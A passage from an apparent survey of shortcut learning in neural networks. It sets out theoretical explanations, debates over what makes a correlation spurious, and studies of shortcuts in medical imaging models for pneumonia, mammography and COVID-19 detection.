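With these two accuracies, the model would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% on an i.i.d. test, where 90% of cases are aligned. In the shifted population it scores 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, so the i.i.d. score would be 48 points too high. However, the core rule would score 100% on the same i.i.d. test, so choosing the model with the higher score would give the right one if training had produced it. That method would fail when the core feature is noisy.

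The model classified the aligned training cases with the spurious feature and got the remaining 100 or so conflicting cases right by memorising their noise. One way to build weights that do this is to multiply the noise in each conflicting case by its label, add up the results and use a small multiple of the sum as the weights on the 298 noise numbers. Each conflicting case's own contribution to the sum raises its margin by 298 units on average. An aligned case contributes nothing to the sum, so its margin changes by zero on average, give or take about 173 units. The more noise numbers there are per conflicting case, the larger the gain is relative to the random change, and the weights can correct the conflicting cases without spoiling the aligned ones. The memorised weights don't help with new conflicting cases, which have different noise, so the model follows the spurious feature and gets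 most of them wrong.

Gradient descent can favor the shortcut because it can require smaller weights. The spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, so a weight of 0.1 on it moves the output as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature when the two features conflict in less than a tenth of the training cases, the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough. In their own experiment, the features conflict in about a tenth of the cases. The proof also covers models with fewer weights than training cases, whereas many researchers had blamed shortcuts on models having too many weights.

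This is close to the geometric skew of Nagarajan and colleagues. In both, the classifier keeps its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and fitting the minority separately. But a nonzero weight on the spurious feature does not always reduce accuracy. Puli and colleagues give an example where such a model still scores 100% on the shifted test. Their theorem is instead about models that do worse than chance on conflicting cases.

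### Controlling the margin

If training for ever larger margins causes the problem, training for equal margins might solve it. A model that uses the spurious feature has larger margins on aligned cases than on conflicting ones, and if a model uses noise, its margins vary from case to case. Puli and colleagues prove that in the linear task, when there are more training cases than weights, the only rule with the same positive margin on every training case uses the core feature alone.

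They tested four losses that push margins towards a common value, which they call margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows to some point, then rises. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to f(x)² to the cross-entropy. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this penalty as spectral decoupling, a remedy for gradient starvation. Another loss matches the cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and treats any larger margin as though it were the same distance below the chosen one. Of the other two, one uses a logarithmic penalty and the other uses a factor that shrinks large outputs. All four improved on ordinary training in the linear task, and the one with the shrinking factor reached nearly perfect test accuracy.

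The gains were smaller on real datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst. The third dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not, and the label is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. The researchers chose the training settings for the first two columns of results using validation data that identified the spurious feature, and chose those for the last two without this information.

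| Collection | Ordinary training, feature known | Four margin-control losses, feature known | Ordinary training, feature unknown | Four margin-control losses, feature unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

Every loss beat ordinary training on every collection. However, each figure is the mean of only two training runs, and the two ordinary runs on CelebA in the first column had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gain there is uncertain. Changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights could also change the result of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think the better settings work by incidentally keeping margins from growing. Even in the best result on Waterbirds, the model misclassifies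 about a fifth of the worst group.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are not the only reason models use shortcuts. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so researchers can split what the network learns into separate patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it.

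Lim and colleagues worked this out for linear networks on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The patterns that belong to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also keep more influence once training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

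πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the cases, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the cases and another with 10%, both with m = 1. If V is 0, both directions get a weight of 1 and the imbalance has no effect. If V is 0.5, the weights are 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, so the larger cluster counts for almost four times as much.

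These weights minimise the squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)². That loss already increases as margins rise above 1, so pressure towards larger margins can't explain why the larger cluster is favoured. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear model trained with cross-entropy ends up with the same relative weights as one trained with squared error. They also trained a small nonlinear network on four clusters of points, and with a strong enough penalty, its boundary settled where squared error would have put it.

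The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they assume different data. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label exactly, so a rule based on it gives every case the same margin and brings the squared error to zero. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, the core feature varies from case to case, and no linear rule can give every case the same margin. The best fit is a compromise weighted toward the larger clusters. Photographs of birds also vary, which may partly explain why margin control helped on Waterbirds without solving it.

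### Predictive features and available features

Scaling the spurious feature by 10 made it easier to use but no more reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

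The researchers generated data from two hidden features and independently varied how predictive and how available each one was. The core feature alone indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut was never more predictive than that. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. Because the core feature was noisy, even the best possible classifier relied on the shortcut to some extent. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear rather than linear units.

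Size has the same effect in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the class of images containing a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the class less reliably. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why they so often become shortcuts. In a version of Waterbirds, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background.

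Hermann and colleagues prove that a wide network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, while a linear network is not. Their proof uses approximations, such as assuming that clusters have very little variance. The bias appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity they analyse, so the proof establishes the bias's direction but gives little information about its size.

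### Where the explanations conflict

Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of bias, yet the linear model of Puli and colleagues did worse than chance. The difference is probably due to noise in the inputs. Hermann and colleagues built each input from the two features alone, so a linear model had no unrelated numbers it could use to memorise the conflicting cases. Puli and colleagues give the same explanation for a 2021 result by Ahuja and colleagues, who concluded that linear models learn only the core feature when it predicts the label perfectly. Lim and colleagues dispute the linear part of Hermann and colleagues' proof for a different reason. Under their formula, the bias in a linear network disappears when the clusters have almost no variance, as Hermann and colleagues assumed.

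Researchers also disagree about whether longer training would help. If networks learn the spurious feature first and correct themselves slowly, as with statistical skew, more steps should reduce the problem. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations fit this explanation when there are enough conflicting cases. If the max-margin classifier itself relies on the spurious feature, more steps move the model towards the shortcut. The linear model of Puli and colleagues still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes. The two explanations can hold for different datasets. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for shortcuts even in the simplest tasks.

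Many of the other explanations are compatible. Simplicity, availability and large eigenvalues are overlapping descriptions of what makes a feature quick to learn, and gradient starvation explains why the quick feature then holds back the learning of others. But Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of starvation applies more narrowly than the general idea. Puli and colleagues show that one of its assumptions fails in their linear task. The spectral decoupling penalty still works there, so it must work for some other reason, and they attribute its success to equal margins.

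The theorems of Nagarajan, Puli, Lim and their colleagues are all about linear models. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, as does the nonlinear half of Hermann and colleagues' proof. The evidence about the deep networks people use in practice comes from experiments.

### Where shortcuts form in deep networks

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts. They made clean and skewed versions of three image collections. The spurious feature carried no information about the label in the clean versions, and it was aligned with the label in nearly every image in the more strongly skewed versions. This feature was a handwritten digit blended into the corner at 75% strength for CIFAR-10, the background for Waterbirds, and the person's gender for CelebA. They divided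 each of four standard image networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean images and the others on skewed ones, keeping everything else the same. They tested every network on clean images.

Training on skewed images raised ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds. When only the last of the six blocks, a single linear layer, was trained on skewed images and the rest on clean ones, more than 99% of the extra error from skewed training disappeared in all four networks on these two datasets, and between 82% and almost 100% disappeared on CelebA. Training the last layer on skewed data therefore adds little error if the earlier layers haven't made the spurious feature easy to use.

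The reverse arrangement, with the first five blocks trained on skewed images and only the last layer on clean ones, also removed most of the extra error (67% to 88% across the three collections). The earlier layers had evidently kept much of the information needed to recognise the core feature, but the last layer had not used it. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw something similar in their simulations, where the spurious feature and XOR ended up in separate units of the same network.

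Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers mostly encode the spurious feature, later layers mostly lose the core feature, and no single block accounts for the whole shortcut. Where a network encodes the spurious feature also depends on the feature. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks did about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit, while the fifth did 59% of the encoding of gender. A remedy aimed at particular layers would therefore have to suit both the data and the network.

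## When is it a mistake to rely on a correlated feature?

Tsoy and Konstantinov, like most researchers who study how shortcuts form, decided in advance which feature was spurious. A developer with a new dataset has to work this out, and can't do so from the data alone, because the answer depends on what the model is for and where people will use it.

### Purpose and population

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines spuriousness relative to a task. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. The paper gives the example of Waterbirds, whose pictures could serve two tasks. If the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, the background is a spurious feature. If it has to sort the birds by habitat, it should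 use the background, and the bird's body becomes the spurious feature.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation in which neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in this sense. But it is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

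Bell and Wang found that very few machine learning papers rely on a causal definition of spurious correlation. Researchers instead object to a correlation on one of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it causes harm. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, for example, Ye et al. call features spurious because their correlations with the label tend to change when the data change. A correlation can be objectionable even when the test score is accurate. People could have good reason to reject a credit-scoring model that relies on race, even if it were exactly as accurate in use as in testing.

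### Four causal structures

Whether a correlation will survive a move to new data depends on what produces it. In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Four simple diagrams can each make a feature correlate with the label:

- cause of the label: feature → label
- effect of the label: label → feature
- common cause: feature ← third factor → label
- selection: feature → inclusion in the dataset ← label

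*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives an example in which the input causes the label. Radiologists outline a tumour on a brain scan, and the outline is the label. Editing the scan would change the outline, but not the other way round. This relation should hold for patients of other ages or with other diets, provided that the training data included scans like theirs. It no longer holds if radiologists at a new hospital follow different outlining rules.

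When skin cancer labels are confirmed by biopsy, the causal direction is from label to image, because the disease changes how the lesion looks. The frequency of each visual sign among malignant and among benign lesions should then stay the same in a new population, but the probability of cancer given the sign also depends on how common cancer is. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones. A lesion with the sign has an 89% chance of being malignant if half of all lesions are malignant, but a 30% chance if only 5% are. The sign is still evidence of cancer, and a developer who knows the new prevalence can correct the model for it. A new camera is harder to correct for because it may change how often the sign is visible.

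A correlation due to a common cause lasts as long as the cause keeps acting in the same way and its values stay in the same proportions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote a review helpful. Suppose 80% of book reviews are positive and 80% are voted helpful, while 40% of clothing reviews are positive and 40% are voted helpful, and that tone and votes are unrelated within each type of product. In an equal mix of book and clothing reviews, 67% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones are voted helpful. On a site that sells only clothing, the rate is 40% for both, so tone doesn't help predict votes.

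Selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist outside the dataset. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, and half of each genre is good. Every romantic comedy gets enough reviews, but only the good horror films do. The collection then holds 50 horror films, all good, and 100 romantic comedies, half of them good. A model trained on it would learn that horror films are better, even though the two genres are equally good across all 200 films.

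This happens because inclusion depends on both genre and quality. Castro and colleagues note that selecting on the image alone, such as by discarding blurred scans, leaves the probability of each label given the image unchanged. Selection based only on the label acts like a change in prevalence. Developers usually can't tell from the images and labels which case applies, so Castro and colleagues advise researchers to reconstruct how the data were gathered and annotated before drawing the diagram.

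### Shortcut, confounder, bias and Clever Hans behaviour

Research communities still use different words for the same problem, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes. Steinmann and colleagues tried to organise the terms. In their account, a spurious correlation is a property of the data and the task, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on one. "Clever Hans behaviour" is another name for using a shortcut.

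The term "confounder" is confusing because it is used in two ways. In causal inference, it means a common cause. Steinmann and colleagues assume that a bird's body and abilities determine both where it lives and whether people class it as a waterbird, so these characteristics are the confounder. Many machine learning papers instead use the word for the image background, the feature the model misuses. Steinmann and colleagues recommend calling the background a shortcut feature and keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning.

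"Bias" is a broader term. Some researchers use "dataset bias" as a synonym for spurious correlation, while "selection bias" and "measurement bias" name ways that data collection can produce one. Steinmann and colleagues call correlations produced this way sampling-induced, and those that also exist outside the dataset, such as the one between waterbirds and water, world-induced. "Historical bias" refers to world-induced patterns that people don't want a model to reproduce. The distinction between sampling-induced and world-induced correlations matters for test scores because a world-induced correlation may well also hold in the target population, sometimes as strongly as in the dataset.

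### Is "amazing" a spurious feature?

Language researchers disagree about whether a single word can ever be a legitimate clue. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious in any task that requires understanding language, because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature.

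They also model how human habits break this condition. Suppose people assembling a dataset discard a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and keep everything else. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is 50% when r is 0 and 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews the same way doesn't change that share.

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues test whether the share p̂ of a word's n occurrences that carry a given label differs from the share p₀ expected by chance:

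z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and found many more suspect words than earlier studies had. They then gave a trained model one word at a time. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 least tied. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

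The test flags smaller and smaller deviations as a dataset grows. A word that appears with one of two labels 52% of the time has a z-score of 0.4 after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000. In a large enough dataset, nearly every common word would count as spurious.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this criterion fails to distinguish two kinds of word. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would leave the label unchanged. In Eisenstein's example, "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" are informative if the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so on this view only "pizza" is spurious. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they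 are much less likely to use "amazing" as an insult.

An example shows where each criterion falls short. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and that nine in ten state their opinion directly ("was amazing", "was awful") while one in ten negates the opposite ("wasn't awful", "wasn't amazing"). A model that calls a review positive whenever it contains "amazing" is right 90% of the time. On reviews by people who use negation half the time, it is right 50% of the time. Relying on "amazing" alone is a shortcut for that second population, as Gardner and colleagues would predict, even though the word does affect the sentiment. But the remedy is to read "amazing" together with "was" or "wasn't", since a model that ignored the word could not do the task.

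In the second population, neither "amazing" nor "wasn't" is informative on its own, so both satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein shows that every word would be uninformative only if language were balanced this way throughout, and real text almost never is. He concludes that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation to be harmful, and that finding the harmful ones takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label depends on many of the features researchers call spurious, so neither criterion fits them.

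The dispute is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately. But they want to remove its correlation with the label from tests of language understanding, because a model could otherwise pass without combining any words.

### Age, sex and race in medical prediction

A patient's age may be as informative as anything in a scan. Suppose a finding appears in 80% of patients with a form of dementia and 20% of those without it. Suppose also that 2% of a younger group and 20% of an older group have the disease. A patient with the finding has a 7.5% chance of having the disease if they are in the younger group and a 50% chance if they are in the older one. If the groups are of equal size, a model that ignores age has to assign both patients a 33% chance.

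*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compares two datasets in which a disease is more common in one group. In the first, Alzheimer's disease is more common in older patients, and age is a recognised risk factor. In the second, skin cancer appears to be more common in one racial group because the groups have unequal access to dermatology clinics, and the data include only patients who reach a clinic. The two cases can look identical in the data. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model in use in an unbiased setting and asking whether the causal pathway would still exist. Age would still raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so the model should use age. Unequal access would be gone, so the model should not rely on the correlation it produced.

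Rebalancing the groups would not solve the problems in their other examples. If hospitals in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, the same disease looks more advanced there, and Jones and colleagues know of no general fix except better data. If software extracts diagnoses from written reports and does worse in Spanish than in English, the labels are unreliable, and researchers may have to relabel the images.

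In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers remove demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined) and six training methods. For each network they measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model misses. This measure is suitable because Veitch and colleagues prove that if the disease causes the image, a model that is invariant to an attribute must make the same errors equally often in each group. Unequal error rates are therefore evidence that a model is not invariant, although equal rates do not prove that it is.

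Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose internal features contained more information about an attribute also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the networks used the attribute.

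On new X-rays from the same Boston collection, ordinary networks detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Corrections that gave more weight to groups with poor results, or that removed information about age from the network's features, closed the gap with little change in AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one). However, when the task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual frequencies).

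Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also did better elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston often weren't fairer elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they compared each network's fairness gap in Boston with its gap on the other collections. The correlation was negative in five combinations, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but weak in three and more clearly positive in the other eight, reaching 0.98 for age and fluid around the lungs.

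A change of hospital can affect groups unequally. A network trained on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients had almost equal error rates for women and men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men. Equalising the error rates at the first hospital could not have prevented this, because they were already almost equal.

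Despite these results, removing demographic information may still be useful. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. There is less evidence about race, because only one of the five external datasets recorded it. A smaller gap also does not always help patients, since it can come from doing worse on the group the model served better.

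### Keeping the feature or removing it

The case for keeping a correlated feature is strongest when the feature carries information about risk that the rest of the input lacks and there is a biological reason to expect the relation to persist, as with age and Alzheimer's disease. Removing age would make the risk estimates too low for older people and too high for younger people. Yang and colleagues accept the use of attributes that directly cause a disease, and suggest sex and breast cancer as an example. They would match the model's reliance on the attribute to its true causal effect. Removing an attribute can also damage the core feature. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing a network to discard an attribute reduced its accuracy, apparently because the network could not separate that attribute from what it needed for the task.

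Removing a correlated feature is most justified when the correlation comes from selection or from a common cause whose mix varies, and when nobody knows how strong the correlation will be in the target population. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain causal conditions, the best invariant model in the training data is also the best invariant model in the target population, however much the non-causal association changes. Under those conditions, a developer can choose a model without target data. A model that uses the feature may still be more accurate where the correlation stays strong, as the cow classifier that relied on the background was. In medicine, however, such a model tends to make errors on patients whose illness doesn't fit the pattern for their group.

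Race is harder to classify than age because its effect on disease may be indirect. Yang and colleagues note that it may work through socioeconomic status, in ways that differ between places and change over time. In terms of the causal diagrams, race then stands in for other causes, and a model that relies on it may be accurate in one city but wrong in another. Yang and colleagues let the people who deploy the model decide whether to use such a stand-in.

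## How large is the gap in medical AI?

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so a correlation learned at one hospital may not hold at another. Researchers measure the effect by comparing a model's scores on two tests. Internal validation uses withheld cases from the same source as the development data, and external validation uses cases from another source, usually another hospital. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to score lower in external validation, although a lower score can have other causes.

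### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first such comparison for networks that read X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

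A standard image network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. But when the two training hospitals were scored separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The pooled score can exceed the scores at both hospitals because AUROC compares pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and pooling adds pairs from different hospitals. If the test set had the same pneumonia rates as the whole collection, about 73% of its pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of these correctly by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH X-ray. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. To reach 0.931 despite its lower scores within each hospital, the network must have ranked at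 least about 98% of those cross-hospital pairs correctly.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens look different at each hospital. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital from the network, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

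The AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana is at least as high as the scores within each training hospital, so the gap of 0.116 comes mostly from the inflated pooled score rather than from worse performance in Indiana. But the Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and its 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap, the researchers drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied. The researchers then trained and tested a network on each group.

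| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap grew from 0.007 with equal rates to 0.258 with the most uneven rates (first row). About two-thirds of that increase came from a higher internal score and one-third from a lower external one. The external part is less certain, because each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about 0.09.

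A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Test images from Mount Sinai would contain the same difference.

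### Pooled scores in breast screening

The same effect appears in mammography, where it also reversed the ranking of three models. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues trained networks to detect cancer in mammograms from a US medical centre and a UK database in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023). The company Whiterabbit AI funded the work. In the test set, cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening exams and 31.4% of the UK ones, because the UK database was designed to include many cancers.

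They trained the first network on all the exams. For the second, they used equal numbers of cancers from the two countries, and equal numbers of healthy exams. For the third, they also left out diagnostic exams, in which cancer is much more common than in routine screening. The table gives each network's AUROC on the screening exams.

| Training data | US and UK pooled | US only | UK only |
|---|---|---|---|
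| All exams | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Countries balanced | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Countries balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled score ranks the networks in the opposite order from the scores within each country, so a developer who relied on it would choose the network that was least accurate in both countries. The US scores are imprecise because only 102 of the US exams showed cancer, but the balanced networks also scored better in the UK, where the scores are based on 590 cancers.

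Tsue and colleagues directly measured reliance on the country. They computed one AUROC from UK cancers and healthy US exams (the aligned cases) and another from US cancers and healthy UK exams (the conflicting cases). For the first network, the two differed by 0.367. Together with the scores in the table, this implies an AUROC of about 0.98 on the aligned cases and 0.61 on the conflicting ones. Even if US cancers are harder to see, most of this difference must have come from what the network learned, because balancing the countries in training cut it to 0.092 on the same exams.

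Tsue and colleagues also looked for a shortcut in the view markers, the labels on a mammogram that show which breast it is and from what angle. They erased the breast from every image and trained a network on the markers alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.691 on the US exams and 0.542 on the UK ones. They explain the US result by noting that images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer (2.6% against 1.2%). But the presence or absence of a marker would by itself give an AUROC of only about 0.59 across all the US test images, so the markers' appearance, or their pattern across the images of one exam, may also have carried information.

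This result shows that the markers contained a usable clue, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network would rely on that clue when the images also showed the breast. The researchers removed the markers from the images used for all their later networks. Even without the markers, a network could distinguish US images from UK ones with an AUROC of 0.954.

Measuring performance separately for each hospital or scanner does not reveal every shortcut. The third network generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer of two scanner models, on which cancer was more common. Adding the same amount to every score from one scanner does not change the ranking of the women examined on it, so the AUROC for that scanner stays the same. But if a clinic recalls every woman who scores above a fixed threshold, it will recall too many from one scanner or too few from the other.

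### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) examined how such teams had built their datasets. Many had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Every systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, then matched the label perfectly, so a network that recognised only the source would make no mistakes in training or in an internal test. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding.

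They trained networks on a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. The networks did well on withheld X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. If that means half of the performance above chance, an AUROC of 0.99 would fall to about 0.75.

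They expected a smaller drop in performance with a second dataset, because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region and the same research team had published them. Networks trained on it also did well on test data from the same dataset but poorly on the first dataset. The negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period, which left enough differences for a network to use.

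DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size was not the cause. The meaning of the label also differed. X-rays in publications probably show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained. The difference in labels is therefore an unlikely explanation, although published cases could still have been more severe.

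They also found direct evidence that the networks used the lettering. When they swapped the left/right markers between one COVID-19-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much less effect.

### Shortcuts that also work at other hospitals

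The half of the performance that survived in the external test may also have come partly from spurious features, because some of them have the same relation to the label in both datasets. For example, the patient's position differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in each. A network can also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from hospitals that weren't in its training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, using sex to predict the disease improves accuracy in both.

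DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This follows if shortcuts caused all of the lost half and at least some of the rest. They did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts, so their conclusion sets an upper limit on the share that came from signs of the disease but does not estimate it.

Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk in detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but it would miss patients who have not yet received treatment, for whom a diagnosis is most useful. An external test reveals this failure only if it includes enough untreated patients.

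### Training data skewed by patient attributes

Many things vary at once in a comparison between hospitals. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, avoided this by changing the training data and keeping the test patients the same. They used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital and from two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

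They first checked which attributes a network could recognise. For sex, the AUROC was 0.96 at the hospital and 1.00 in both public collections. For age, split at 60 or 63 years, it was 0.90 and 0.95 in the public collections but only 0.72 at the hospital, which had far fewer X-rays. The network also recognised obesity (0.91) and pacemakers (0.97) at the hospital.

They then trained networks to diagnose heart failure in the hospital's data and pneumonia in the public collections. In the skewed training sets, the attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, as it would if every patient with heart failure were a woman and every patient without it were a man. In the similarly sized comparison sets and in the test set, the attribute was unrelated to the diagnosis.

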